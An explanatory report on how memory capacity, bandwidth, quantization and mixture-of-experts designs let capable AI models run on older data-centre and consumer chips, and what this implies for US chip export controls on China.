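# How AI capabilities spread to older and consumer chips, and what this means for chip export controls

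## What limits the running of an AI model on a given chip

The AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents run on specialised processors (AI chips, or accelerators) that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Many of these chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw the images in video games. The US company NVIDIA supplies about two thirds of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year.

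AI capabilities keep spreading to cheaper hardware. When a model needs the newest data-centre chips at release, a comparable one that runs on much less powerful hardware usually appears some months later. In 2025, Epoch AI found that one top gaming card, at under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. How much export limits on the newest chips achieve therefore depends largely on which of a chip's resources runs out first, and that differs between running a model for one person, running it for millions, and training a new one.

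### Weights, tokens, training and inference

A language model consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Qwen3 32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, has about 32 billion of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, has about 1.8 trillion. A language model processes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and produces its output one token at a time.

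Training is the computation that sets a model's weights. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, uses a very large number of chips for weeks. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time someone uses it.

Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet. One such model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, set a record in November 2026 on Epoch AI's combined index of model capability, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Anyone can download and run the weights of open-weight models, such as the Qwen models. A user's own hardware limits only what they can do with weights they have, so somebody who rents access to a closed model needs no AI chip of their own.

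### Which chips count as legacy hardware

The term "legacy hardware" covers three groups of machines, and age is only part of what defines them:

- Earlier data-centre accelerators, such as NVIDIA's A100 from 2020 and the H800, an export version of a later chip. Chinese companies bought large numbers of both in 2022 and 2023.
- Consumer machines, meaning gaming cards and laptops. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming card dates from 2025 and belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the company's data-centre chips of the time.
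- Chips that trail the leading edge because of export limits or older factories. The H20 is in this group, as are Huawei's Ascend chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain because US controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips.

The H20 is newer than the H100, the 2022 chip that it resembles. NVIDIA kept the H20's arithmetic speed low to comply with US export rules, but the chip has better memory than the H100. *Ban the H20*, a guest essay by Somala in the newsletter ChinaTalk that calls for tighter controls, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that NVIDIA produced more than a million H20s in 2024.

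Chips also stay in wide use well after developers stop training frontier models on them. According to Epoch AI, among leading chips since NVIDIA's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

### Three numbers on a data sheet

Memory capacity, in gigabytes (GB), is how much data the chip can hold close to its processors. Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes or terabytes per second, is how fast the chip can move that data to the processors. Arithmetic speed is how many additions and multiplications the chip can do per second. Engineers measure this in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and one teraflop (TFLOPS) is a trillion FLOP/s.

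The arithmetic speeds of different chips can only be compared fairly in the same number format, because halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles the speed, as a rule of thumb. NVIDIA rates its current data-centre chip, the Rubin GPU, at 4,000 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers and 17,500 with 8-bit numbers. It also lists 50,000 for 4-bit numbers, but that figure assumes the chip can skip many of the multiplications.

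### Whether the model fits

The memory that a model needs follows from a short formula:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache

Developers commonly publish weights in 16-bit form, or 2 bytes each. A 32-billion-parameter model in that form takes 64 GB before it processes any text, twice the 32 GB on an RTX 5090, the best gaming card. To fit the model on that card, an owner has to store each weight in fewer bits. Many of the models that Epoch AI listed as candidates for a single card are about this size, so the finding about gaming cards already relies on that compression.

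The KV cache, short for key-value cache, stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value, that each layer of the model has computed for every earlier token in the text. The model needs them to produce each new token, so the chip keeps them in memory to avoid computing them again at every step. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. At long lengths it takes up about as much memory as the model's weights, or more, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs.

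Because a model's weights take up a fixed amount of memory, a modest cut in capacity can remove much of the space left for the cache. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised inference chips, gives figures for BLOOM, an older open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, whose weights take up 352 GB in 16-bit form. Eight chips with 80 GB each, the H100's capacity, have room left for about 66,000 tokens of cache. Eight chips with 64 GB each have room for about 35,000, so a 20% cut in memory removes nearly half the cache. Newer designs have much smaller caches than BLOOM (Somala credits a technique from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with a cut of over 90%), but any reduction in memory still comes out of the space for the cache. On an 80 GB A100, the 32-billion-parameter model leaves at most 16 GB for the conversations of everyone using it.

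### How fast one user gets an answer

A model that fits may still be slow. Each output token depends on the one before, so the chip has to finish a token before it can start the next, and for each one it has to bring all the weights from memory to the processors, along with the cache. This gives an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For each token, an ordinary model reads all its weights and its cache. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, so they read far fewer bytes. In a short conversation the cache is small enough to ignore, so the 32-billion-parameter model on an A100 can generate at most 2,039 GB/s ÷ 64 GB, or about 32 tokens per second. If the cache grew as large as the weights, the limit would fall to 16.

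The chip's arithmetic speed sets a separate, much higher limit. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 64 billion for this model, and an A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed it could produce nearly 4,900 tokens a second, about 150 times what its memory bandwidth allows, so its processors spend most of their time waiting for data. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) makes the same comparison for a 7-billion-parameter model on the A100 and finds a bandwidth limit near 145 tokens per second and an arithmetic limit in the tens of thousands.

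The table applies the formula to a range of chips. The A100 figures come from NVIDIA's data sheet, the Rubin figures from NVIDIA's product page, and the H100, H200 and B200 figures from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The H20 figures come from Somala, and the gaming card figures come from CodeSOTA's *RTX 5090* (2026), a page on a hardware-comparison site.

| Chip | What it is | Memory | Bandwidth | Limit for one user, 64 GB model |
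|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | NVIDIA data-centre chip, 2020 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 32 tokens/s |
| H100 | NVIDIA data-centre chip, 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 52 tokens/s |
| H20 | NVIDIA chip for the Chinese market | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 63 tokens/s |
| H200 | NVIDIA data-centre chip, H100 with more memory | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 75 tokens/s |
| B200 | NVIDIA data-centre chip, 2024 | 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 125 tokens/s |
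| Rubin GPU | NVIDIA's current data-centre chip | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 300 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming card, 2025 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | does not fit |

These speeds are upper limits, and real systems run slower. But 32 tokens a second is about 24 English words a second, several times faster than most people read, so the oldest chip in the table is fast enough for one person having one conversation.

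The gaming card is limited by its memory capacity. Its bandwidth is more than half the H100's, and *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts its price at about $2,000, against $25,000 or more for an H100. A laptop with 128 GB of memory holds the 64 GB model easily but is limited by bandwidth, because laptop memory is much slower than the stacked memory on a data-centre chip. At a round 500 GB/s, the limit would be about 8 tokens per second, which is usable for a chat but slow for a program that writes thousands of lines.

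Huawei's chips are harder to rank by their specifications, because their performance depends in good part on software. Somala reports that DeepSeek reached 60% of the H100's inference performance on Huawei's Ascend 910C after tuning its software for the chip.

### Why reading a prompt is different from writing an answer

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt and builds the cache, and in decode, it generates the answer token by token. The formula for tokens per second describes decode. In prefill, every token of the prompt is available from the start, so the chip can load a block of weights from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. Each byte it moves therefore supports far more arithmetic than in decode.

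With the same 64 GB model, prefill for a prompt of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, needs about 640 trillion operations, at two operations per parameter per token. An A100 at its peak speed does them in about two seconds, while reading the weights once takes three hundredths of a second. A Rubin GPU does the arithmetic in about a sixth of a second, so the newer chip's arithmetic speed does speed up prefill.

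*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) tested models including one with 32 billion parameters and found that computing throughput limited prefill, while memory bandwidth limited decode. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system, estimates that decode moves roughly 100 times more data per operation than prefill for the Qwen3 models.

The rule has exceptions. *SPAD*'s simulations show that prefill becomes more sensitive to memory bandwidth when the prompt is very short, around 64 tokens, because the chip uses each load of weights for fewer tokens. Very long prompts have a similar effect, because the work of relating every token to every other grows with the square of the prompt's length.

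Arithmetic speed hardly affects decode when a chip serves one chatbot user, but it matters a good deal to a company with a million customers, because the company can batch their requests. The chip loads the weights once and uses them to produce one token for each user in the batch, which spreads the time spent moving the weights across the group. In the *SPAD* simulations, a decode chip with less arithmetic capacity than an H100 fell behind it once the batch reached 256 users. A chip still has to read a separate cache for each user, however, so the part of the computation that uses the cache stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* points out. Large batches also make each user wait longer for each token, and the gains in throughput shrink as batches grow.

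Data centres can exploit the difference by running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. An operator with H20s could use them for decode, where their memory bandwidth helps, and reserve chips with faster arithmetic for prefill. A personal computer usually has to do both jobs itself, as noted in *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for such machines.

AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps, have made prefill more important. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, describes the typical pattern in its benchmark for agent workloads: results from software tools make the prompt long, the answer is often only a few hundred tokens, and most of the text is repeated in the next step's prompt. For a step with 50,000 tokens of prompt and 300 of output, an A100 running the 64 GB model would need about 10 seconds for the prompt and 9 for the answer,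 even at peak speed and ignoring the time to read the cache. A Rubin GPU would need about one second for each. If the A100 still has the previous step's cache in memory, it avoids most of the 10 seconds for the prompt, so memory capacity also limits speed.

### Why training favours the newest chips

Training is more like prefill than decode because all the text is available in advance, so the chip works on many tokens at once. For each batch, the chip runs the model forwards, then backwards to work out how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Arithmetic is the main constraint. Somala estimates that training typically uses 30 to 50% of a GPU's arithmetic capacity, while generating tokens uses about 10%.

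Training a frontier model also takes far more work than one chip can do in a reasonable time. Developers split the job among thousands of chips that exchange results throughout, so the speed of the links between them matters. An A100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 600 GB/s and a Rubin GPU at 3,000 GB/s. Somala cites An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, who observed that many of China's supposed 10,000-GPU clusters are disconnected groups of GPUs in different places or assigned to different models. These clusters are poorly suited to training a frontier model, but they can still do inference because each copy of a model needs only a few chips close together.

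This is why older chips are said to lose less at inference than at training. From the A100 to the Rubin GPU, arithmetic speed with 8-bit numbers rose about 28-fold and bandwidth about 9-fold, so an A100 is much further behind when arithmetic limits speed. The same pattern appears between chips of the same generation. Somala reports that the H20 beats the H100 by 20% on peak tokens per second and has 25% less delay between tokens at small batch sizes, despite its limited arithmetic speed.

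Somala goes further and estimates that a GPU one generation old might deliver 60 to 70% of the current generation's inference performance. That fits the A100, which has 61% of the H100's memory bandwidth. It does not fit later generations, since the H100 has 42% of the B200's bandwidth and the B200 has 42% of the Rubin GPU's. Somala's broader argument assumed that bandwidth grows about 1.6-fold every two years, but it grew about 2.4-fold every two years between the H100 in 2022 and the Rubin GPU in 2026. Arithmetic speed still grew faster over the whole period, but NVIDIA has recently put a lot of effort into memory.

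Newer evidence also suggests that the claim does not extend to large services. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for agent-style inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If inference depended less on the newest chips than arithmetic did, one would expect inference capacity to have grown more slowly.

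NVIDIA's marketing also suggests that new hardware improves inference more than training. The company projects that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs will train models with a quarter of the chips its Blackwell predecessor needs, and run them at a tenth of the cost per token. The comparison is loose because it sets a number of chips against a cost, and the figures are a seller's projections. They concern very large models spread across a rack of chips with fast links between them, where a larger gain at inference is plausible. But a 32-billion-parameter model running on a single A100 still generates up to 32 tokens per second.

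## Quantization: storing a model in fewer bits

Quantization means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits than the usual 16, so that a larger model fits on a given chip. Anyone who has the weights can do it, often in a few hours on one GPU, and companies such as Red Hat publish quantized copies of popular open-weight models. Quantization introduces a small error in nearly every weight.

### Rounding to a short list of values

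The simplest method works on groups of weights, often 32 or 128 at a time. A program finds the weight in the group that lies furthest from zero and derives a step size from it, which engineers call the scale. It divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number. The file then holds the whole numbers, plus one scale per group. When the model runs, the chip multiplies each whole number by its scale and gets back an approximation of the original weight. For N bits, as Lin, Tang and colleagues write in *AWQ* (2023), the formulas are:

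scale = largest absolute weight in the group ÷ 2^(N−1)

stored integer = round(weight ÷ scale)

restored weight = scale × stored integer

A 4-bit integer can take 16 values, from −8 to 7. Suppose a group holds the four weights 0.33, −0.80, 0.12 and 0.46. The largest absolute value is 0.80, so the scale is 0.80 ÷ 8 = 0.10.

| Original weight | Weight ÷ scale | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
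|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.46 | 4.6 | 5 | 0.50 | +0.04 |

No error in this group can exceed 0.05, half a step. (If the largest weight had been positive, it would have rounded to 8, which a 4-bit integer cannot hold, so the program would store a 7 or use a slightly larger step.) A layer of the model multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds the products, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. With all four inputs equal to 1, the original weights sum to 0.11 and the restored ones to 0.10.

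Two bits can represent only four integers, from −2 to 1. The scale for the same group becomes 0.40, so 0.33 and 0.46 both round to 0.40, and 0.12 rounds to zero.

The groups are small because one unusually large weight, positive or negative, sets the scale for its whole group. If the −0.80 had been −8.0, the 4-bit scale would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Small groups add little storage, since a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

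At 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model from the previous section takes about 16 GB. An RTX 5090 can hold that with nearly 16 GB left for the cache. The card reads all 16 GB for each token, so its bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s limits one user to roughly 110 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects published timings for models of 9 to 20 billion parameters. One of these models, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, took about 10 GB at 4 bits and ran at 98 tokens per second on an A100, about half of what the chip's bandwidth would allow. At the same ratio, the RTX 5090 would produce around 55 tokens per second.

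### Rounding after training, during it, or from the start

Plain rounding works well at 8 bits but loses noticeably more accuracy at 4. Two methods from 2022 and 2023, both still widely used, reduced the loss enough to make 4 bits practical. They first run a small sample of text through the model to see which rounding errors matter, a step called calibration.

GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights one after another. After rounding each weight, it adjusts the remaining ones to offset the resulting error in the layer's output. Compressing a 175-billion-parameter model took about four GPU-hours, and the result ran on a single A100.

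AWQ relies on the observation that 1% or less of a model's weights, those that multiply the largest inputs, matter far more than the rest. It scales these weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor. The product stays the same, but the rounding error shrinks. In the example above, doubling 0.33 gives 0.66, which rounds to 0.70, and halving that gives 0.35, so the error falls from 0.03 to 0.02. Lin and colleagues tested AWQ on a 6.7-billion-parameter model at 3 bits. Plain rounding raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 10.9 to 23.5, while AWQ raised it only to 11.4.

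A developer can also use quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model learns weights that still work after rounding. This does not reduce the computation needed for training, as Kumar, Ankner and colleagues point out in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), because the chip still multiplies in high precision. It also requires a training run and training data, so developers usually first try rounding the weights after training. Low-precision training also rounds the activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. This does reduce the computation, but only on chips that can multiply in the chosen format.

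Some developers now release models already in 4-bit form. OpenAI post-trained its two gpt-oss models with over 90% of their weights at 4.25 bits each. Post-training is the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model, with 117 billion parameters, fits on one 80 GB GPU, and the smaller one runs in 16 GB. OpenAI tested the models in this form, so users lose no further quality to rounding.

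NVIDIA trained its largest Nemotron model with 4-bit arithmetic from the start. To measure the effect, its engineers branched off from the main run at three points and continued each branch in 16 bits for a while. The branches' training loss, a measure of prediction error, differed from the main run's by less than 0.4% on average, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). An earlier white paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), found that the gap shrank as models grew, and that a few sensitive layers had to stay in higher precision.

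### Quality at 8, 4 and 2 bits

Rounding to 8 bits usually has almost no effect on standard test scores, and rounding to 4 bits usually lowers them by a point or two. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations, including some on the smaller reasoning models that DeepSeek released in 2025. The 32-billion-parameter model lost less than a point on average at both 8 and 4 bits, well within the variation between runs. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, dropped from a score of 50.0 to 46.8 at 4 bits. *Towards Green AI* (2026) also found that rounding affects larger models less, and that 8-bit versions mostly stayed within 2.5% of full-precision performance.

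Kadvani and colleagues compared accuracy as well as speed. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions, 8-bit versions stayed within 0.77 points of the 16-bit model, and 4-bit versions lost between 0.43 and 1.43 points. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, two of the 4-bit models lost about 4 points, which is probably a real loss because it is more than three times the test's sampling error. Several other published differences, including every one on the coding test HumanEval, were too small to distinguish from chance.

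The choice of quantization method can matter more than the number of bits. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B scored about 3 points lower than the full-precision model and needed 54 GB instead of 148 GB. An 8-bit version scored 65.1%, against 95.3% at full precision.

Below 4 bits, results vary more. In *Any-Rate* (2026), four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters kept an average of 95% of their 16-bit accuracy across eight tests at 3.5 bits, and 69% at 2 bits. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), models at 2 bits kept about 90% of their accuracy on question answering, but between 51% and 100%, depending on the model, on tasks that require writing out text. The choice of calibration text also starts to matter below 4 bits. In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026), adding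 examples from the affected kinds of task raised average accuracy at 2 bits by 1.83 points.

The best recent result at very low bit widths is from *NariQ* (Kim, 2026), which compressed Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, to between 2 and 3 bits per weight. At 2.5 bits, the file takes 8.4 GB and the model does nearly as well on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, as it does at 16 bits.

| Bits per weight | Model | Test | Score at 16 bits | Score after rounding | Source |
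|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Average of three reasoning tests | 76.3 | 75.6 | Kurtić and colleagues |
| 8 | Qwen3-14B | MMLU | 78.9 | 78.1 | Kadvani and colleagues |
| 4 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Average of three reasoning tests | 76.3 | 75.9 | Kurtić and colleagues |
| 4 | Qwen3-14B | MMLU | 78.9 | 77.7 | Kadvani and colleagues |
| 4 | Qwen3-14B | GSM8K | 88.4 | 84.2 | Kadvani and colleagues |
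| 4 | Llama-3.1-70B | Questions on patient records | 95.3 | 92.1 | *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval* |
| 3 | Qwen3.8-27B | AIME | 97.7 | 98.3 | Kim |
| 2.5 | Qwen3.8-27B | AIME | 97.7 | 96.5 | Kim |
| 2 | Qwen3.8-27B | AIME | 97.7 | 86.0 | Kim |

People who run very large models at home often use different bit widths for different parts of the model. One file of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, stores most of its weights in about 2 bits each and the parts most sensitive to quantization in 8, for a total of 80.8 GB. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, estimates that this lowers the model's score by slightly more than the 1 to 3 index points usual for a 4-bit model, but gives no measurement.

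### Long documents

Most of these tests use short prompts, and rounding reduces performance more when the prompt is long. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models, mostly on prompts of 64,000 tokens or more. The 8-bit versions lost less than 1% on average. The versions made with three 4-bit methods lost 1.8%, 2.7% and 6.9%, and the losses grew with the length of the prompt.

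Some results are much worse than the averages. With the weakest of the 4-bit methods, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59% on a multilingual test of finding facts hidden in long texts, while Qwen-2.5 72B gained slightly. Some popular software uses this method as its default 4-bit option, so a user who accepts the defaults may get a much worse model than the benchmark tables suggest. Accuracy also fell up to five times as much in other languages as in English.

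### Agents

AI agents use long contexts and take many steps, so small errors have more chances to add up. Final scores at 4 bits are fairly reassuring. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding models that had a tool for running their own programs and found no statistically significant loss at 4 bits. But the models solved at most 14% of the problems, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss, and the largest model's score dropped by about 3 points. The smallest model also worked differently after quantization. At 16 bits it solved 17 problems without using the tool, while under AWQ it solved none that way but more with the tool.

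*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a final score can hide damage from quantization. The researchers tested customer-service agents in 456 simulated conversations for each setting. For Gemma 4 31B, Google's open-weight model, the success rate in a telecom setting barely moved between 16 bits (66.7%) and 4 bits (65.4%). But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, which gave the agent room to recover. When the researchers counted only conversations with two failures or fewer, the gap in success rate grew from 1.3 percentage points to 16.7.

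Rounding made Gemma much more prone to a mistake it already made, but added almost no new kinds of mistake. Qwen 3.6, which rarely made that mistake at 16 bits, was unaffected, as were all the telecom agents at 8 bits. Someone choosing a model to run at 4 bits could therefore learn a good deal from how often it fails at 16 bits.

Small experiments on quantization can be misleading. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit agents recovered from temporary tool failures on twenty tasks. For one model, the difference ranged from 50 points in favour of 4 bits to 35 points in favour of 8 bits, depending on the prompt.

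The weakness of very low bit widths shows most clearly on long software tasks. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls each on average. An earlier 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.9% on AIME, nearly the same as at 16 bits, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. Kim suspected the calibration text, because many methods use short passages from the web, which are very different from what agents write. He instead calibrated on tokens that the 16-bit model had written during agent sessions. His versions solved 47 tasks at 3 bits, 46 at 2.5 bits and 33 at 2 bits, compared with 44 for the 16-bit model. Each model had one attempt per task, so the differences among the 16-bit, 3-bit and 2.5-bit scores are noise. The result covers only one model, but it suggests that the lower limit for agents is nearer 2.5 bits than 4 if the rounding is done carefully.

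### Heavily trained models lose more

Developers now train small models on far more text than was once thought efficient, because this makes them better at no extra cost to the user. It may also make them harder to compress. Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small language models and rounded them afterwards to different widths. They fitted the added loss with this formula:

added loss = C × (D^a ÷ N^b) × e^(−P ÷ c)

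Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits after rounding, and the other letters are fitted constants. Since a and b are similar, the damage depends roughly on the number of training tokens per parameter, and it grows exponentially as P falls. The proposed explanation is that a model trained on more text packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. In some of the experiments, extra training eventually made the rounded model worse.

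The models in those experiments had at most 1.7 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as the running example. Later work is consistent with the idea that using fewer bits has a similar effect to using a smaller model. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) used this idea to build a formula from models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that more text also does harm beyond some point when a model is trained in low precision, and that this point comes later with larger models and more bits. *QuEST* (2025) improved the method of rounding during training and found the best trade-off at about 4 bits.

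The Llama 3.1 family allows a rough check at a realistic size. Meta trained all three models on a similar amount of text, so the smallest had the most tokens per parameter. On the harder of two sets of academic tests, Kurtić and colleagues found that the 4-bit versions kept 96.1% of the original score at 8 billion parameters, 97.4% at 70 billion and 98.9% at 405 billion. Smaller models lost more, as the formula predicts. But even the 8-billion-parameter model, trained on roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter, lost little, so the effect is not yet a serious obstacle at 4 bits.

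### Number formats that older chips lack

Rounding weights saves memory on any chip, but whether it also speeds up the arithmetic depends on which number formats the chip can multiply in. The values an 8-bit integer can represent are evenly spaced. An 8-bit floating-point number (FP8) has an exponent, so its values are close together near zero and further apart for large numbers. This spacing suits activations because a few of them can be 100 times larger than the average.

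The A100 can multiply 8-bit integers but not 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), according to *Supported Hardware*, the compatibility table for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. An A100 can still load an FP8 file, but it has to convert the weights to a wider format before multiplying. The H100 and H20 can multiply both formats. Blackwell chips also support NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format, according to Red Hat's *Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats*, so a gaming card from 2025 can compute in a format that an H100 cannot.

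For a single user, storing weights in fewer bits speeds up a model even if the chip still multiplies in 16 bits, because memory bandwidth is the bottleneck and smaller weights relieve it. In timings by Kadvani and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model on an A100 ran 1.52 times as fast with 8-bit weights and 2.12 times as fast with 4-bit weights, although the chip did all the multiplication in 16 bits. The 4-bit speedup fell to 1.64 times with a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, where arithmetic takes a larger share of the time. In a batch of 256 users on an H100, a 4-bit version of Gemma 3 12B was only 1.02 times as fast as the 16-bit version. A busy service on A100s that uses 4-bit or FP8 files therefore saves memory but may gain little speed.

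An operator of A100s can use 8-bit integers instead of FP8. On four A100s handling many requests at once, Kurtić and colleagues measured 1.87 times the 16-bit throughput for a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit integers, and 1.64 times with 4-bit weights. Part of both gains probably comes from the freed memory, which lets the chips hold more conversations. FP8 on four H100s gave a similar 1.77 times. Integers take more work than FP8, which needed no calibration. With 8-bit integers, the 70-billion-parameter model lost noticeable accuracy until the researchers applied a further technique that shifts the difficulty of quantization from the activations to the weights.

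The H20 does not have this problem. For a single user, it ran a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model about twice as fast in FP8 as in 16 bits. On long prompts, FP8 was 1.68 times as fast as 16 bits, and 4-bit weights were 1.42 times as fast.

The lowest bit widths also depend on software. Kim tuned the program that runs the 2- to 3-bit files for Blackwell GPUs. Other GPUs run these files more slowly, and on cards older than the A100's generation, the work falls back to the CPU.

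## Sparse models, offloading and faster serving

Quantization shrinks each weight, but an ordinary model still uses all of its weights for every token. Many of the largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of weights and use a twentieth of them or less for each token, so they need a lot of memory but fairly little bandwidth.

### Many weights, few in use

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates the current token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which holds most of the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part consists of many small blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts and picks a few, and the chip runs only those. A dense model uses all its weights for every token.

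DeepSeek V4 Flash, released in April 2026, is a useful example because many people have timed it on modest hardware. It has 43 layers with 256 experts each, and the router picks six per layer. DeepSeek's model card lists 284 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active for each token, with the experts in 4-bit numbers and most other weights in 8-bit. The memory formula from the first section still counts all the parameters, but the speed limit depends only on the active ones:

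tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter + cache read)

One expert takes 13.4 MB (Guo 2026, *Ostinato*), so six experts in each of 43 layers take about 3.5 GB. The other active weights, roughly 6.5 billion at 8 bits, add 6.5 GB. The chip therefore reads about 10 GB per token, and the A100's bandwidth of 2,039 GB/s allows up to 200 tokens per second. The whole model file is about 156 GB, and a dense model of that size would be limited to 13 tokens per second.

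The memory requirement doesn't shrink in the same way. Two A100s could hold the file with only 4 GB to spare, too little for caches and working space. Two H20s have 192 GB in total, and *Deploying DeepSeek‑V4‑Flash Locally on 2 × NVIDIA H20 (96 GB)*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, describes running the model on such a pair.

Comparisons on the same hardware show the effect on speed most clearly. On an Apple laptop with 128 GB of memory, a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits ran at 8 to 12 tokens per second, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, which has 117 billion parameters but only 5.1 billion active, ran at 40 to 60 tokens per second on the same laptop.

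Extra experts barely slow a model down, so developers keep adding them. In September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4 Flash's successor, V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active when it processes a prompt and 16 billion when it generates text. It also has 196 billion parameters of lookup tables, according to Helix (2026). Guo's copy took 335 GB, even with some experts compressed to 2 or 3 bits per parameter. A PC with 192 GB of memory can hold V4 Flash but not V4.1 Flash.

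### Offloading

A PC has fast memory on its graphics card and slower, cheaper system memory that serves the main processor (CPU). Offloading means keeping most of the model in system memory and only the busiest parts on the card. When the router picks an expert that is not on the card, the program can either copy it over the PCIe link, which connects the card to the rest of the machine, or have the CPU run it from system memory.

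System memory in a desktop delivers roughly 50 to 90 GB/s, against 1.8 TB/s on an RTX 5090. With a sparse model, only the missing experts have to come from there:

time per token ≈ bytes read on the card ÷ card bandwidth + bytes of missing experts ÷ system-memory bandwidth

*FreeToken* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran V4 Flash on one RTX 5090 at 22 to 25 tokens per second. The card had room for about 11% of the experts. The program kept the most recently used experts there, but 39% of expert reads still had to come from system memory. Those reads came to about 1.35 GB per token, which takes 18 milliseconds at the measured 77 GB/s. Reads on the card add 5 milliseconds. The formula therefore gives a ceiling of about 45 tokens per second, and the real system reached about half of that.

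Which experts a program keeps on the card matters a good deal. With the same space, 59% of reads missed the card under one rival program's placement rule and 89% under another's. *FreeToken* was 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as the best rival on each task.

Posts on X spread this result in August 2026 as "about 24 tokens per second". One post, shared by Hesamation (2026), compared it with an RTX 4090 running the dense Llama 3 70B at about 2 tokens per second in 2024. The newer card explains little of the difference, since Guo ran V4 Flash at about 20 tokens per second on a single RTX 4090D, a Chinese-market version of the 4090. Llama 3 70B takes about 40 GB at 4 bits, and the 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so at least 16 GB has to be read from system memory for every token. That alone takes at least a fifth of a second.

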